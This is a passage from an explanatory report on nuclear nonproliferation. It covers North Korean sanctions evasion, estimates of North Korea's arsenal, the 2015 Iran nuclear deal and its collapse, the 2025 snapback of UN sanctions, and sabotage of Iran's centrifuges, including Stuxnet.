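Much of the smuggling happens at sea. A North Korean tanker switches off the transponder that broadcasts its position, or broadcasts another ship's identity, and meets a foreign tanker in open water. The crews transfer the fuel by hose, and the seller's papers show a different destination. The UN panel of experts reported in March 2024 that North Korea had received more than 1.5 million barrels of refined oil by mid-September 2023, three times the limit for the whole year. Such totals rest on satellite sightings of tankers and guesses about how full they were, and China and Russia have disputed them. North Korea exports coal in a similar way. The panel put illegal coal exports at 3.7 million tonnes, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019, and said much of the coal went by barge to Chinese ports.

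Those barges could not have unloaded unless Chinese officials ignored them. China accounts for well over 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, so no embargo works without its cooperation. It enforced the 2017 bans strictly at first, as the 2018 export figures show, but later relaxed enforcement. Goldschmidt blamed China's early resistance to sanctions on its fear of a North Korean collapse, and that fear never went away. In May 2022, after new ICBM tests, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have cut the oil caps by a quarter. This was the first veto of sanctions on North Korea since they began in 2006.

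Resolution 2397 gave governments until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money abroad. One government told the panel that more than 100,000 were still working in about 40 countries in 2023, sewing clothes, waiting tables or building flats, and handing most of their wages to the state. Russia has admitted many of its North Korean workers on student visas. A few thousand other North Koreans work remotely as programmers for foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The panel estimated the programmers' income at $250 million to $600 million a year.

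Stealing cryptocurrency pays North Korea better than exporting goods. The UN panel was investigating 58 suspected attacks between 2017 and 2023, with losses of about $3 billion. In the largest theft so far, in February 2025, hackers broke into the computer of a developer of the software that the exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. They altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved what looked like a routine payment and sent away about $1.5 billion. The analysis company Chainalysis put North Korea's total for 2025 at $2 billion, more than five times its recorded exports for 2024. North Korea does not keep all of it, because brokers take a cut for converting stolen coins into cash and exchanges freeze some of them. The trade bans do nothing to stop these thefts, which don't require a ship to dock or a Chinese buyer to take a risk.

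The war in Ukraine then made Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, a customer for North Korean arms. According to a group of eleven governments that now monitors the sanctions, North Korea sent Russia as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, along with more than 11,000 soldiers. The sales broke an embargo that Russia had voted for. In return, the group says, Russia supplied air-defence equipment and more than a million barrels of refined oil, twice the annual cap. North Korea also saw how its missiles performed in combat.

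### Russia closes the expert panel

The UN Security Council created the panel of experts in 2009. Its eight members investigated sanctions evasion and reported twice a year, and the Council had to renew their mandate annually. On 28 March 2024 thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel shut down on 30 April. Russia argued that the sanctions had become outdated and wanted them all to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. Russia also had an obvious interest in ending the panel, which had begun to report on North Korean arms going to Russia.

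Russia could not have repealed the sanctions themselves. They have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the Security Council had to renew the panel every spring, so any permanent member could close it with a veto.

Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the UN panel. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. The team can pool its members' intelligence, name ships and companies, and publish what it likes. This freedom to publish is an improvement on the UN panel, which worked by consensus, so its Russian and Chinese experts could delay or dilute findings. But the team has no UN mandate, so governments outside it have no duty to answer its questions. Its membership also makes it easy for China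 and Russia, whose ports and banks matter most, to dismiss it as a Western project. Its first report, in May 2025, covered Russia's arms purchases, and its second, that October, covered hacking and remote workers. Any penalties have to come from the members' national sanctions.

### The programme in late 2026

The inspectors who left in 2002 came back in 2007, when the Six-Party Talks produced a temporary shutdown at Yongbyon. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested its second bomb the next month. In 2010 it showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. The IAEA has had no access since 2009 and relies on satellite images and what North Korea publishes.

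Work on North Korea's newest plant, a building at Yongbyon, started in mid-December 2024, and the exterior was largely finished by early June 2025, according to satellite analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told his Board that the building resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Satellite images could not show what was inside, and in April 2026 American military intelligence still called it only a "probable" enrichment facility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*. Kim Jong Un toured the plant in June 2026, and state media published the photographs.

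The IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant by matching the photographs to images taken during construction. The photographs indicate centrifuges on both floors, and the agency thinks there is room for up to 28 cascades, the linked centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to the same report, described in The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), an annex at Kangson appears to have started work in January. In November Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending the older Yongbyon plant since mid-September and had finished the outside by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). A South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment sites every day.

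VERTIC, a London research group specialising in verification, estimates that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson now have a combined capacity of about 90,900 units of separative work a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's conclusion that this could yield about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. That is enough for about thirteen bombs, counting one IAEA significant quantity, or 28 kilograms, per bomb. An ideal plant would produce about 470 kilograms from the same capacity, so VERTIC's estimate allows for some inefficiency. Plutonium now matters much less. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that one recent reprocessing campaign yielded 4 to 6 kilograms, enough for about one bomb.

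The most careful public estimate of the arsenal comes from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. They think that in January 2026 North Korea had probably assembled about 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. The rival figures vary widely:

| Who gave the figure | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA, April 2026 | "a few dozen" |
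| President Trump, August 2026 | 57 |
| Kristensen and Korda, for January 2026 | about 60 assembled, material for at least 90 |
| South Korea's defence minister, August 2026 | 80–120 |
| Researcher at a South Korean defence institute | 130–150 |

Euronews (2026) reported Grossi's figure and his remark that output was "not easy to calculate" without a visit. The minister, Ahn Gyu-back, later said his range came from a private research institute, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* gives the highest figure and adds that the total could reach 400 by 2040.

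Much of the spread in warhead estimates comes from uranium. Analysts can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made from its size and the steam over its cooling plant, but a centrifuge hall gives off little that a satellite can see, and some halls may still be unknown. In the highest estimate, uranium accounts for 115 to 131 of the warheads and plutonium for only 15 to 19. Kristensen and Korda also separate bombs that exist from bombs that North Korea could make, which several of the other analysts do not.

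### Did the sanctions fail?

The sanctions failed to achieve what the resolutions demanded, which was that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons completely. It had perhaps ten when the trade bans began and has about sixty now. According to a Bloomberg analysis summarised by the news site RBC-Ukraine, American efforts to curb the programme have also failed.

Defenders of sanctions argue that the arsenal would have grown faster without them. That is plausible but hard to show. Banned parts cost more and take longer to arrive when bought through front companies, and the arms embargo stopped some customers from buying North Korean missiles. But North Korea already had the main ingredients of a uranium bomb. It mines its own uranium and had a working centrifuge plant in 2010, six years before the Council first restricted its coal exports. It built new enrichment halls in 2024 and 2025, with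 every resolution still in force. If sanctions slowed the programme, they probably did so more by making missile components scarce than by limiting the material for warheads.

The better evidence that the sanctions hurt is what North Korea offered for relief. When Kim met Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he proposed to dismantle the facilities at Yongbyon if the UN Security Council lifted the civilian parts of its five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. He showed no such interest in lifting the older bans on arms and luxuries. Trump wanted more, since Yongbyon was not the only enrichment site, and the talks collapsed. Whether Trump was wrong to refuse depends on how much enrichment was already going on elsewhere. Either way, the trade bans had given Washington some bargaining power, and it got nothing for it. Afterwards North Korea closed its border for Covid, its thefts grew, and Russia began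 to buy its shells. By 2026 Kim was asking for much more. He has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects the North's status as a nuclear state.

China and Russia never fully enforced sanctions on North Korea, apart from about a year and a half after the autumn of 2017, when China cut trade sharply, so some argue that sanctions were never really tried. North Korea stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles in that period and went to summits, which suggests that pressure worked, although Kim said he stopped because the weapons were ready. But China was never willing to sustain full enforcement, because it would have risked the collapse of a neighbour to remove weapons that mainly threaten America and its allies. If sanctions could work only with China taking that risk, its refusal should count as a flaw in the policy.

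### Living with the arsenal

No government in the region admits to having accepted the weapons. In March 2026, the United States, South Korea and Japan told the IAEA's Board that they remained committed to "complete denuclearization", according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States* (2026). Ahn told parliament that Seoul could "never officially acknowledge" the North as a nuclear power. Kim could use such recognition to demand an end to the sanctions. After the IAEA's members passed another critical resolution in September, his sister, Kim Yo-jong, called the country's nuclear status "absolute" and those who still hoped to reverse it "idiots", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

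North Korea's neighbours rely on deterrence, the threat of retaliation so severe that an attack would never be worthwhile. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and its 2022 nuclear strategy stated that Kim's government could not use a nuclear weapon and survive. Since 2023 American and South Korean officials have planned together for a nuclear crisis. South Korea also has many conventional missiles that it could aim at the North's leaders. Deterrence protects the North too. Fear of a second Korean War helped dissuade the United States from bombing Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korea had one or two bombs at most, and a strike today would be far riskier. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American intelligence agencies think Kim sees the weapons as a "guarantor of regime security". If his aim is to survive, he has good reason not to start a nuclear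 war.

Deterrence has held for twenty years, but only against full-scale war. In 2010 an explosion that an international investigation blamed on a North Korean torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. That November the North shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Fear of escalation limited Seoul's response both times. Deterrence has not stopped nuclear exports either. American intelligence concluded that North Korea helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. A crisis could also give both sides reasons to shoot first. South Korea plans to destroy the North's launchers before they fire, while a 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command. Kristensen and Korda think that the North's smaller warheads are meant to widen its options for using them.

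The ICBMs raise a problem that Western Europe faced in the Cold War. South Koreans have to believe that an American president would defend Seoul even if it put an American city at risk. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of them wanted their country to have its own bomb. Ahn said again in August 2026 that the government had no such plan and would rely on the alliance. To build a bomb lawfully, South Korea would have to leave the NPT through Article X, as North Korea did.

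## The 2015 Iran deal and how it collapsed

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group said at a press conference that Iran was building nuclear plants it had never reported to the IAEA. Inspectors visited the sites the following February, including a centrifuge plant under construction at Natanz in central Iran. By November 2003 they had found that Iran had imported uranium, fed some of it into test centrifuges, tried to enrich more with lasers and separated a little plutonium, all without reporting it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), former American officials later said that Washington had known about at least some of the sites. Iran could have done most of this work lawfully if it had told the inspectors, so its secrecy made other governments suspect a weapons programme.

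### Early talks and more centrifuges

In October 2003, France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, persuaded Iran to pause enrichment voluntarily. Iran also signed the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA's Board held off reporting it to the UN Security Council. But the Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently, while Iran regarded the pause as temporary. In 2005 Iran offered to keep its enrichment programme small and under constant inspection, but the Europeans refused. Iran restarted uranium conversion that August under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. That summer the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions.

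Iran kept adding centrifuges. About 160 were enriching uranium in the spring of 2006, and by November 2013 it had installed about 15,400 at Natanz, of which 8,800 were running. In September 2009 it admitted to building a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It said it had reported Fordow in time because the old 180-day rule for new plants still applied. Iran had accepted the stricter 1992 rule in 2003 and renounced it in 2007, although its safeguards agreement did not let it do so alone. In 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20%.

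### How the oil and bank sanctions worked

The Security Council's sanctions, last tightened in June 2010, mainly covered arms, missiles and the nuclear programme. The United States and the European Union targeted oil, which earned about 80% of Iran's export income. Under an American law of December 2011, foreign banks that handled oil payments for Iran's central bank risked losing their accounts in the United States, and few large banks can do without the dollars those accounts provide. The United States exempted a country's banks for six months at a time if the country bought less Iranian oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports* lists China, India, Japan and South Korea among the buyers that accepted these terms in 2012.

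The European Union had been buying about a quarter of Iran's oil exports, but it stopped in July 2012. It also banned European companies from insuring tankers that carried Iranian oil to anyone else. These companies covered about 95% of the world's tankers, so even willing buyers struggled to find a ship. Exports dropped below a million barrels a day that month. They recovered a little when Asian governments began guaranteeing the cargoes and China and India accepted an Iranian insurer.

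Iran's crude exports fell from an average of 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012 and 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013). Output fell from 3.7 million barrels a day to 2.8 million. Oil revenue dropped from $95 billion in 2011 to at most $69 billion in 2012. From February 2013, American rules kept Iran's oil revenue in accounts in the buyers' countries, where Iran could use it mostly for local goods. Inflation rose above 50%, according to USIP, a peace institute that the US Congress founded.

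The pressure took time to affect Iranian policy. In January 2012, experts broadly agreed that the 2011 sanctions had not hurt enough to change the leadership's mind, according to *Iran Sanctions*, a regularly updated report for Congress (Katzman, 2012). A year later, Katzman (2013) reported that important Iranian leaders were considering a compromise. In June 2013, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted.

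Washington had changed its position too. The Bush administration had insisted on no enrichment, but in secret talks in Oman, Obama's envoys indicated they could accept a limited programme. The interim deal of November 2013 provided for a future "mutually defined enrichment programme", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, though American officials still denied that Iran had any right to enrich. Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and froze most of its programme. In return, it received $700 million a month of its own oil money while the two sides negotiated.

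Sanctions made Iran want a deal, but they had not stopped it from adding centrifuges, and little suggests it would ever have agreed to give up enrichment entirely. The final agreement resembled what Iran had offered the Europeans in 2005, except that by 2013 Iran had thousands of centrifuges to bargain with.

### What Iran gave up

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal six days later. Most of the deal's limits ran from January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required nuclear steps and sanctions relief began.

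| Subject | What Iran accepted | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 5,060 enriching uranium, all of the oldest type and all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, which holds about 203 kg of uranium | January 2031 |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | January 2031 |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of spent fuel | January 2031 |
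| Centrifuge parts | IAEA surveillance of all rotor tubes and bellows | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore | IAEA monitoring of everything the mills produce | January 2041 |
| Weapons design | None of a list of activities useful for a bomb | No end date |

By January 2016 Iran had disposed of 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016). It had also taken out the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year.

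American officials said that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The separative work formula gives much the same answer. Twenty-eight kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,800 units of work if a state starts from plenty of reactor-grade uranium. Starting with only 203 kilograms at 3.67%, it could make just over a quarter of the bomb material from that stock and would need natural uranium for the rest, which raises the total to about 4,400 units. If each of Iran's old centrifuges does 0.9 units a year, a common estimate, the results are:

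| Situation | Work needed | Centrifuges running | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 1,800 units | 8,800 | 2.7 months |
| Fewer centrifuges, same stock | 1,800 units | 5,060 | 4.8 months |
| Fewer centrifuges, 300 kg limit | 4,400 units | 5,060 | 11.6 months |

The cap on the uranium stock therefore added more time than the cut in running centrifuges, although it received less attention. The calculation assumes that Iran would not reconnect its stored centrifuges. Inspectors watched these continuously, so they would have seen any attempt.

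### Watching the supply chain

Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material. Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA also tracked what Iran would need for a secret plant, from uranium ore to the spinning parts of centrifuges. To cheat without being caught, Iran would have had to build a separate hidden supply of both. At Natanz, instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals transmitted their condition, so the agency could monitor the plant between visits. Inspectors could enter the plant daily. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had stopped applying in 2006, and to seek its ratification by October 2023.

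The deal set a timetable for access to sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its suspicions and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy it, the IAEA could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on how to resolve its concerns. If they failed, a Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes from the commission's eight members were enough for a decision, so the United States and the Europeans did not need Russia or China.

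Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. It might have been enough to remove computers or equipment for testing explosives, but traces of uranium are much harder to get rid of. A bigger weakness was that the deal set no deadline for the exchange of questions before the formal request, so the real delay could be longer.

### How snapback defeats a veto

Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators got around this by having the Security Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back. The procedure, called snapback, has four steps:

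1. A government that thinks another has broken the deal complains to the Joint Commission. The complaint can also go to foreign ministers and an advisory board. This stage takes up to 35 days unless the members extend it.
2. If the complaint is still unresolved, the government can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
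4. If the resolution fails, the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Russia could vote for a resolution to keep sanctions relief, but it could not stop the United States, Britain or France from vetoing that resolution. Pierre Goldschmidt had long wanted the Council to agree on its response to a violation before one happened, and it had now done so for Iran.

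However, snapback could only restore all the UN sanctions or none, so it was a poor response to a small violation. Iran also stated in the text that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. The power to use snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

### The United States leaves

Iran kept to the limits, with minor exceptions. Its stock of heavy water, which reactors like the one at Arak need, slightly exceeded the 130-tonne limit twice in 2016, and both times Iran exported the surplus. The Obama and Trump administrations both certified that Iran was complying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. But Trump objected to the terms, and on 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions.

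The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement* points out that Trump could have used the deal's own procedures to stop carrying it out, but chose not to. He would have had to allege a serious Iranian violation, and the inspectors had not found one. The procedures would also have let him bring back the UN sanctions, since nobody could have overridden an American veto. By leaving first, he gave up that power, which was the strongest legal tool the United States had against Iran.

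In August 2020, the Trump administration tried to use the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, even though the United States had left the deal. In its letter to the United Nations (2020), it argued that leaving a political deal could not change a Security Council resolution, and that Resolution 2231 listed the United States as a participant. The Council's president replied that a country that had withdrawn could not use the procedure. Most members agreed, including Britain and France, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

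The United States could impose its sanctions without anyone's approval. Temporary exemptions for Iran's main oil customers ended in May 2019, and Iran's oil output fell from about 2.6 million barrels a day early that year to 2.1 million, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. European governments wanted to keep trading, but their companies had far more business in the United States than in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project. The E3 set up INSTEX, a payment channel that avoided dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it.

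The negotiators had prepared carefully for Iranian cheating but hardly at all for an American exit. If Iran violated the deal, the United States could punish it by cutting it off from the banks. If the United States broke its own promises, Iran's only real remedy was to stop keeping the limits, which the deal existed to prevent. The United States, whose sanctions gave the deal its force, was the first to leave. From late 2018 Iran suffered the main penalty for cheating while it was still complying, so it had much less reason to continue.

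### Iran's breaches, 2019–2021

Iran first waited to see what the Europeans could do. Rouhani had promised in May 2018 to keep to the deal as long as Iran received its economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018). Exactly a year after the American exit, he announced that Iran would start reducing its compliance. He cited the passage of the deal in which Iran had warned that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The E3 rejected this reading. Surprisingly, the American government has accepted that Iran could stop meeting its commitments once the sanctions returned.

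In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit and enriched slightly above 3.67%. It began using more advanced centrifuges in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. Each step was small enough to reverse, and Iran said it would reverse them all if the sanctions ended. In January 2020 Iran stopped observing any limit on the number of centrifuges, though it still let inspectors in.

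Iran took much larger steps after its leading nuclear scientist was assassinated in November 2020. Parliament ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to curb inspections if the sanctions continued. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and made a small amount of uranium metal, which is useful for bombs. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz, it started enriching to 60%. No country without nuclear weapons had a convincing civilian need for so much uranium enriched to that level.

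Iran at first let the IAEA's cameras keep recording and promised to hand over the footage if the deal was revived. In June 2022 it had the agency remove the cameras. The IAEA says it has permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran made, so even a restored deal could not have started from a reliable count. In early 2023 a Pentagon official told Congress that Iran's breakout time was about twelve days. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about eight bombs if enriched further.

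### Why the deal did not come back

Biden wanted to rejoin the deal, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. By March 2022 negotiators had an almost complete text. Russia, newly under sanctions for invading Ukraine, then held it up by demanding protection for its trade with Iran. Iran wanted Washington to remove the Revolutionary Guards, its most powerful military force, from the American list of terrorist organisations, and Biden refused. That summer Iran insisted that the IAEA first close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The talks had failed by autumn, when Iran was suppressing mass protests and supplying drones to Russia.

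Iran also wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave the deal again. Biden could not give one, because the deal was a political commitment that any successor could abandon. A treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Biden could not get, and a president can usually leave a treaty too. Iran could have asked for compensation in advance or kept more of its centrifuges as insurance, but the Americans had little reason to accept either.

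### The case for and against the deal

The critics' best argument is about the expiry dates. The limit on centrifuge numbers would have ended in January 2026, and the limits on enrichment and uranium stocks in January 2031. Iran could then have built an industrial enrichment plant with the world's approval. Obama conceded in 2015 that Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero by the deal's final years. On this view, Iran would have given up about a dozen years of enrichment in exchange for permanent acceptance of its programme, while sanctions relief paid for its militias abroad.

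The deal contained no limits on missiles. Resolution 2231 merely called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and only for eight years. Trump's officials argued that if Iran kept improving its missiles while its nuclear programme was paused, it would be more dangerous when the pause ended.

Critics also say the IAEA closed its investigation of Iran's past nuclear work too soon. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and its Board then closed the matter so that the deal could go ahead. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from Tehran that contained far more detail. Inspectors later found processed uranium at three places Iran had never declared. Iran explained one but not the other two, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, accused it of trying to sanitise the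 sites. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The Agreed Framework with North Korea had also put off questions about past nuclear work, and in both cases inspectors lacked a reliable baseline.

Defenders reply that the IAEA needed wide access to find those traces, and that Iran had restored this access under the deal. As for the expiry dates, the Additional Protocol and the ban on weapons work were meant to outlast the other limits, and a later government could have negotiated an extension. The two limits that did most to lengthen breakout time still had more than twelve years to run when Trump left the deal. Had they held, Iran would have entered the summer of 2025 with 300 kilograms of reactor-grade material. In May 2018, Trump's secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, issued twelve demands for a better agreement, including an end to enrichment, and Iran met none of them.

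Iran did not enrich above 4.5% until Trump had lost the 2020 election, so supporters of his policy argue that the pressure may have been working and that Biden eased it too soon. The timing fits, but by that November Iran already had twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed and was preparing better centrifuges. Critics of the deal were right that it postponed the problem, but the US withdrawal brought the danger they expected in the 2030s forward to 2021.

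### Snapback in September 2025

The E3 had lodged a formal complaint in January 2020 but spent the next five years trying to save the deal. By the summer of 2025 they had only a few months left to use snapback. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June, and inspectors could no longer check its uranium. On 28 August the E3 notified the Security Council. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let the inspectors do their work and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the E3 said Iran had not seriously engaged with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said his country had made workable proposals of its own.

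On 19 September the Security Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin. The old sanctions resolutions took effect again on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They included an arms embargo, limits on missile work, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on all enrichment, as RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025) reported. The European Union restored its own oil and banking sanctions soon afterwards. The economic effect was smaller than it would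 have been in 2016, because American sanctions had already driven most Western companies out of Iran.

Russia, China and Iran deny that any of this was valid. They argue that the E3 had broken their own commitments and so lost the right to complain. The Europeans did keep some sanctions in October 2023 that the deal required them to lift. The three countries also say the E3 never completed the dispute procedure. The E3 reply that they began it in 2020, although the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that any government had acted under it. The Europeans have the better case on the text of Resolution 2231, because it requires only that a participant notify the Council, and they had never left the deal, unlike the United States. The objection about the dispute procedure is stronger, since the deal calls for a good-faith effort to exhaust it first. No court has ruled on either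 point.

Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports Russia and China's position that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the whole Iranian nuclear file off the Council's agenda. Most other members think the six earlier resolutions are in force. The disagreement has hindered oversight of the sanctions. The committee responsible formally exists again, but in September 2026 it had no chair and no experts, according to The National (2026). On 17 September, an American proposal to extend the mandate of the committee's expert panel won eleven votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. Two years earlier, Russia had closed the North Korean panel by vetoing its extension.

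Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make governments enforce them. The American ambassador Tammy Bruce accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA. If the restored resolutions are valid, both transfers are illegal. Russia would veto any Security Council attempt to punish it.

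## Sabotage and the June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States had been trying to break Iran's centrifuges for at least fifteen years before they bombed them. President George W. Bush did not want to back an Israeli air strike on Natanz, and he doubted that negotiations would stop Iran in time. According to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), his military planners offered a third option, a cyber operation called Olympic Games. It produced Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected the control system at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at speeds that broke them, while the operators' screens showed normal readings recorded weeks earlier.

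### Stuxnet, the killings and the explosions

The IAEA's cameras recorded the damage, but its inspectors could not tell what had caused it. Warrick reported in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that workers carried 900 to 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out between late 2009 and the spring of 2010. Iran replaced them quickly, and its output of low-enriched uranium held steady or rose slightly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond noted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, so ordinary wear may account for some of the losses.

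Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the worm may even have left Iran better off. That seems too strong, because Iran would presumably have expanded faster if it had not been replacing broken machines, and it had a limited supply of the special metals needed to make them. Bush also needed something to reassure Israel, and Israel did hold off bombing until 2025, though the worm can hardly be the only reason.

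Assassins killed four scientists linked to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and a fifth, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Fakhrizadeh had led Iran's weapons work before 2003. Nobody has shown how much these deaths delayed the programme, but Fakhrizadeh's killing prompted the law under which Iran resumed 20% enrichment.

The attacks of 2020 and 2021 did more damage than Stuxnet. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian judged from satellite images that the main section was probably beyond repair (*Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, 2020). Iranian officials admitted a delay of months (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program*, 2020).

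In April 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel knocked out the main and backup power at Natanz's underground plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) says about half the cascades stopped working. The Jerusalem Post quotes an estimate of up to 15 damaged cascades with 164 to 174 centrifuges each, or roughly 2,500 in total. Two months later a drone hit a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj, near Tehran.

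| Attack | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | 900–1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months; output held steady |
| Natanz explosion, July 2020 | Assembly hall for advanced centrifuges | Iran started a replacement inside a mountain |
| Natanz power supply, April 2021 | Roughly 2,500 centrifuges; output down by more than half | Almost complete by November 2021 |
| Karaj drone strike, June 2021 | Workshop for centrifuge parts | Iran moved work to Isfahan and repaired the workshop |

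Six days after the April attack, Iran began enriching to 60%. Arab News' *Iran accelerates enrichment of uranium to near weapons-grade, IAEA says* (2021) describes this as a response to the explosion, though Iran might have done it anyway to gain leverage in the Vienna talks. The Institute calculated that the damage had lengthened Iran's breakout time by a little over two weeks, from 1.75 months to 2.3. By November Iran had replaced the lost centrifuges from its spares. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) then put the breakout time at as little as three weeks, because Iran could now start from uranium at 20% and 60%. *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020) had warned the summer before the attack that sabotage could backfire.

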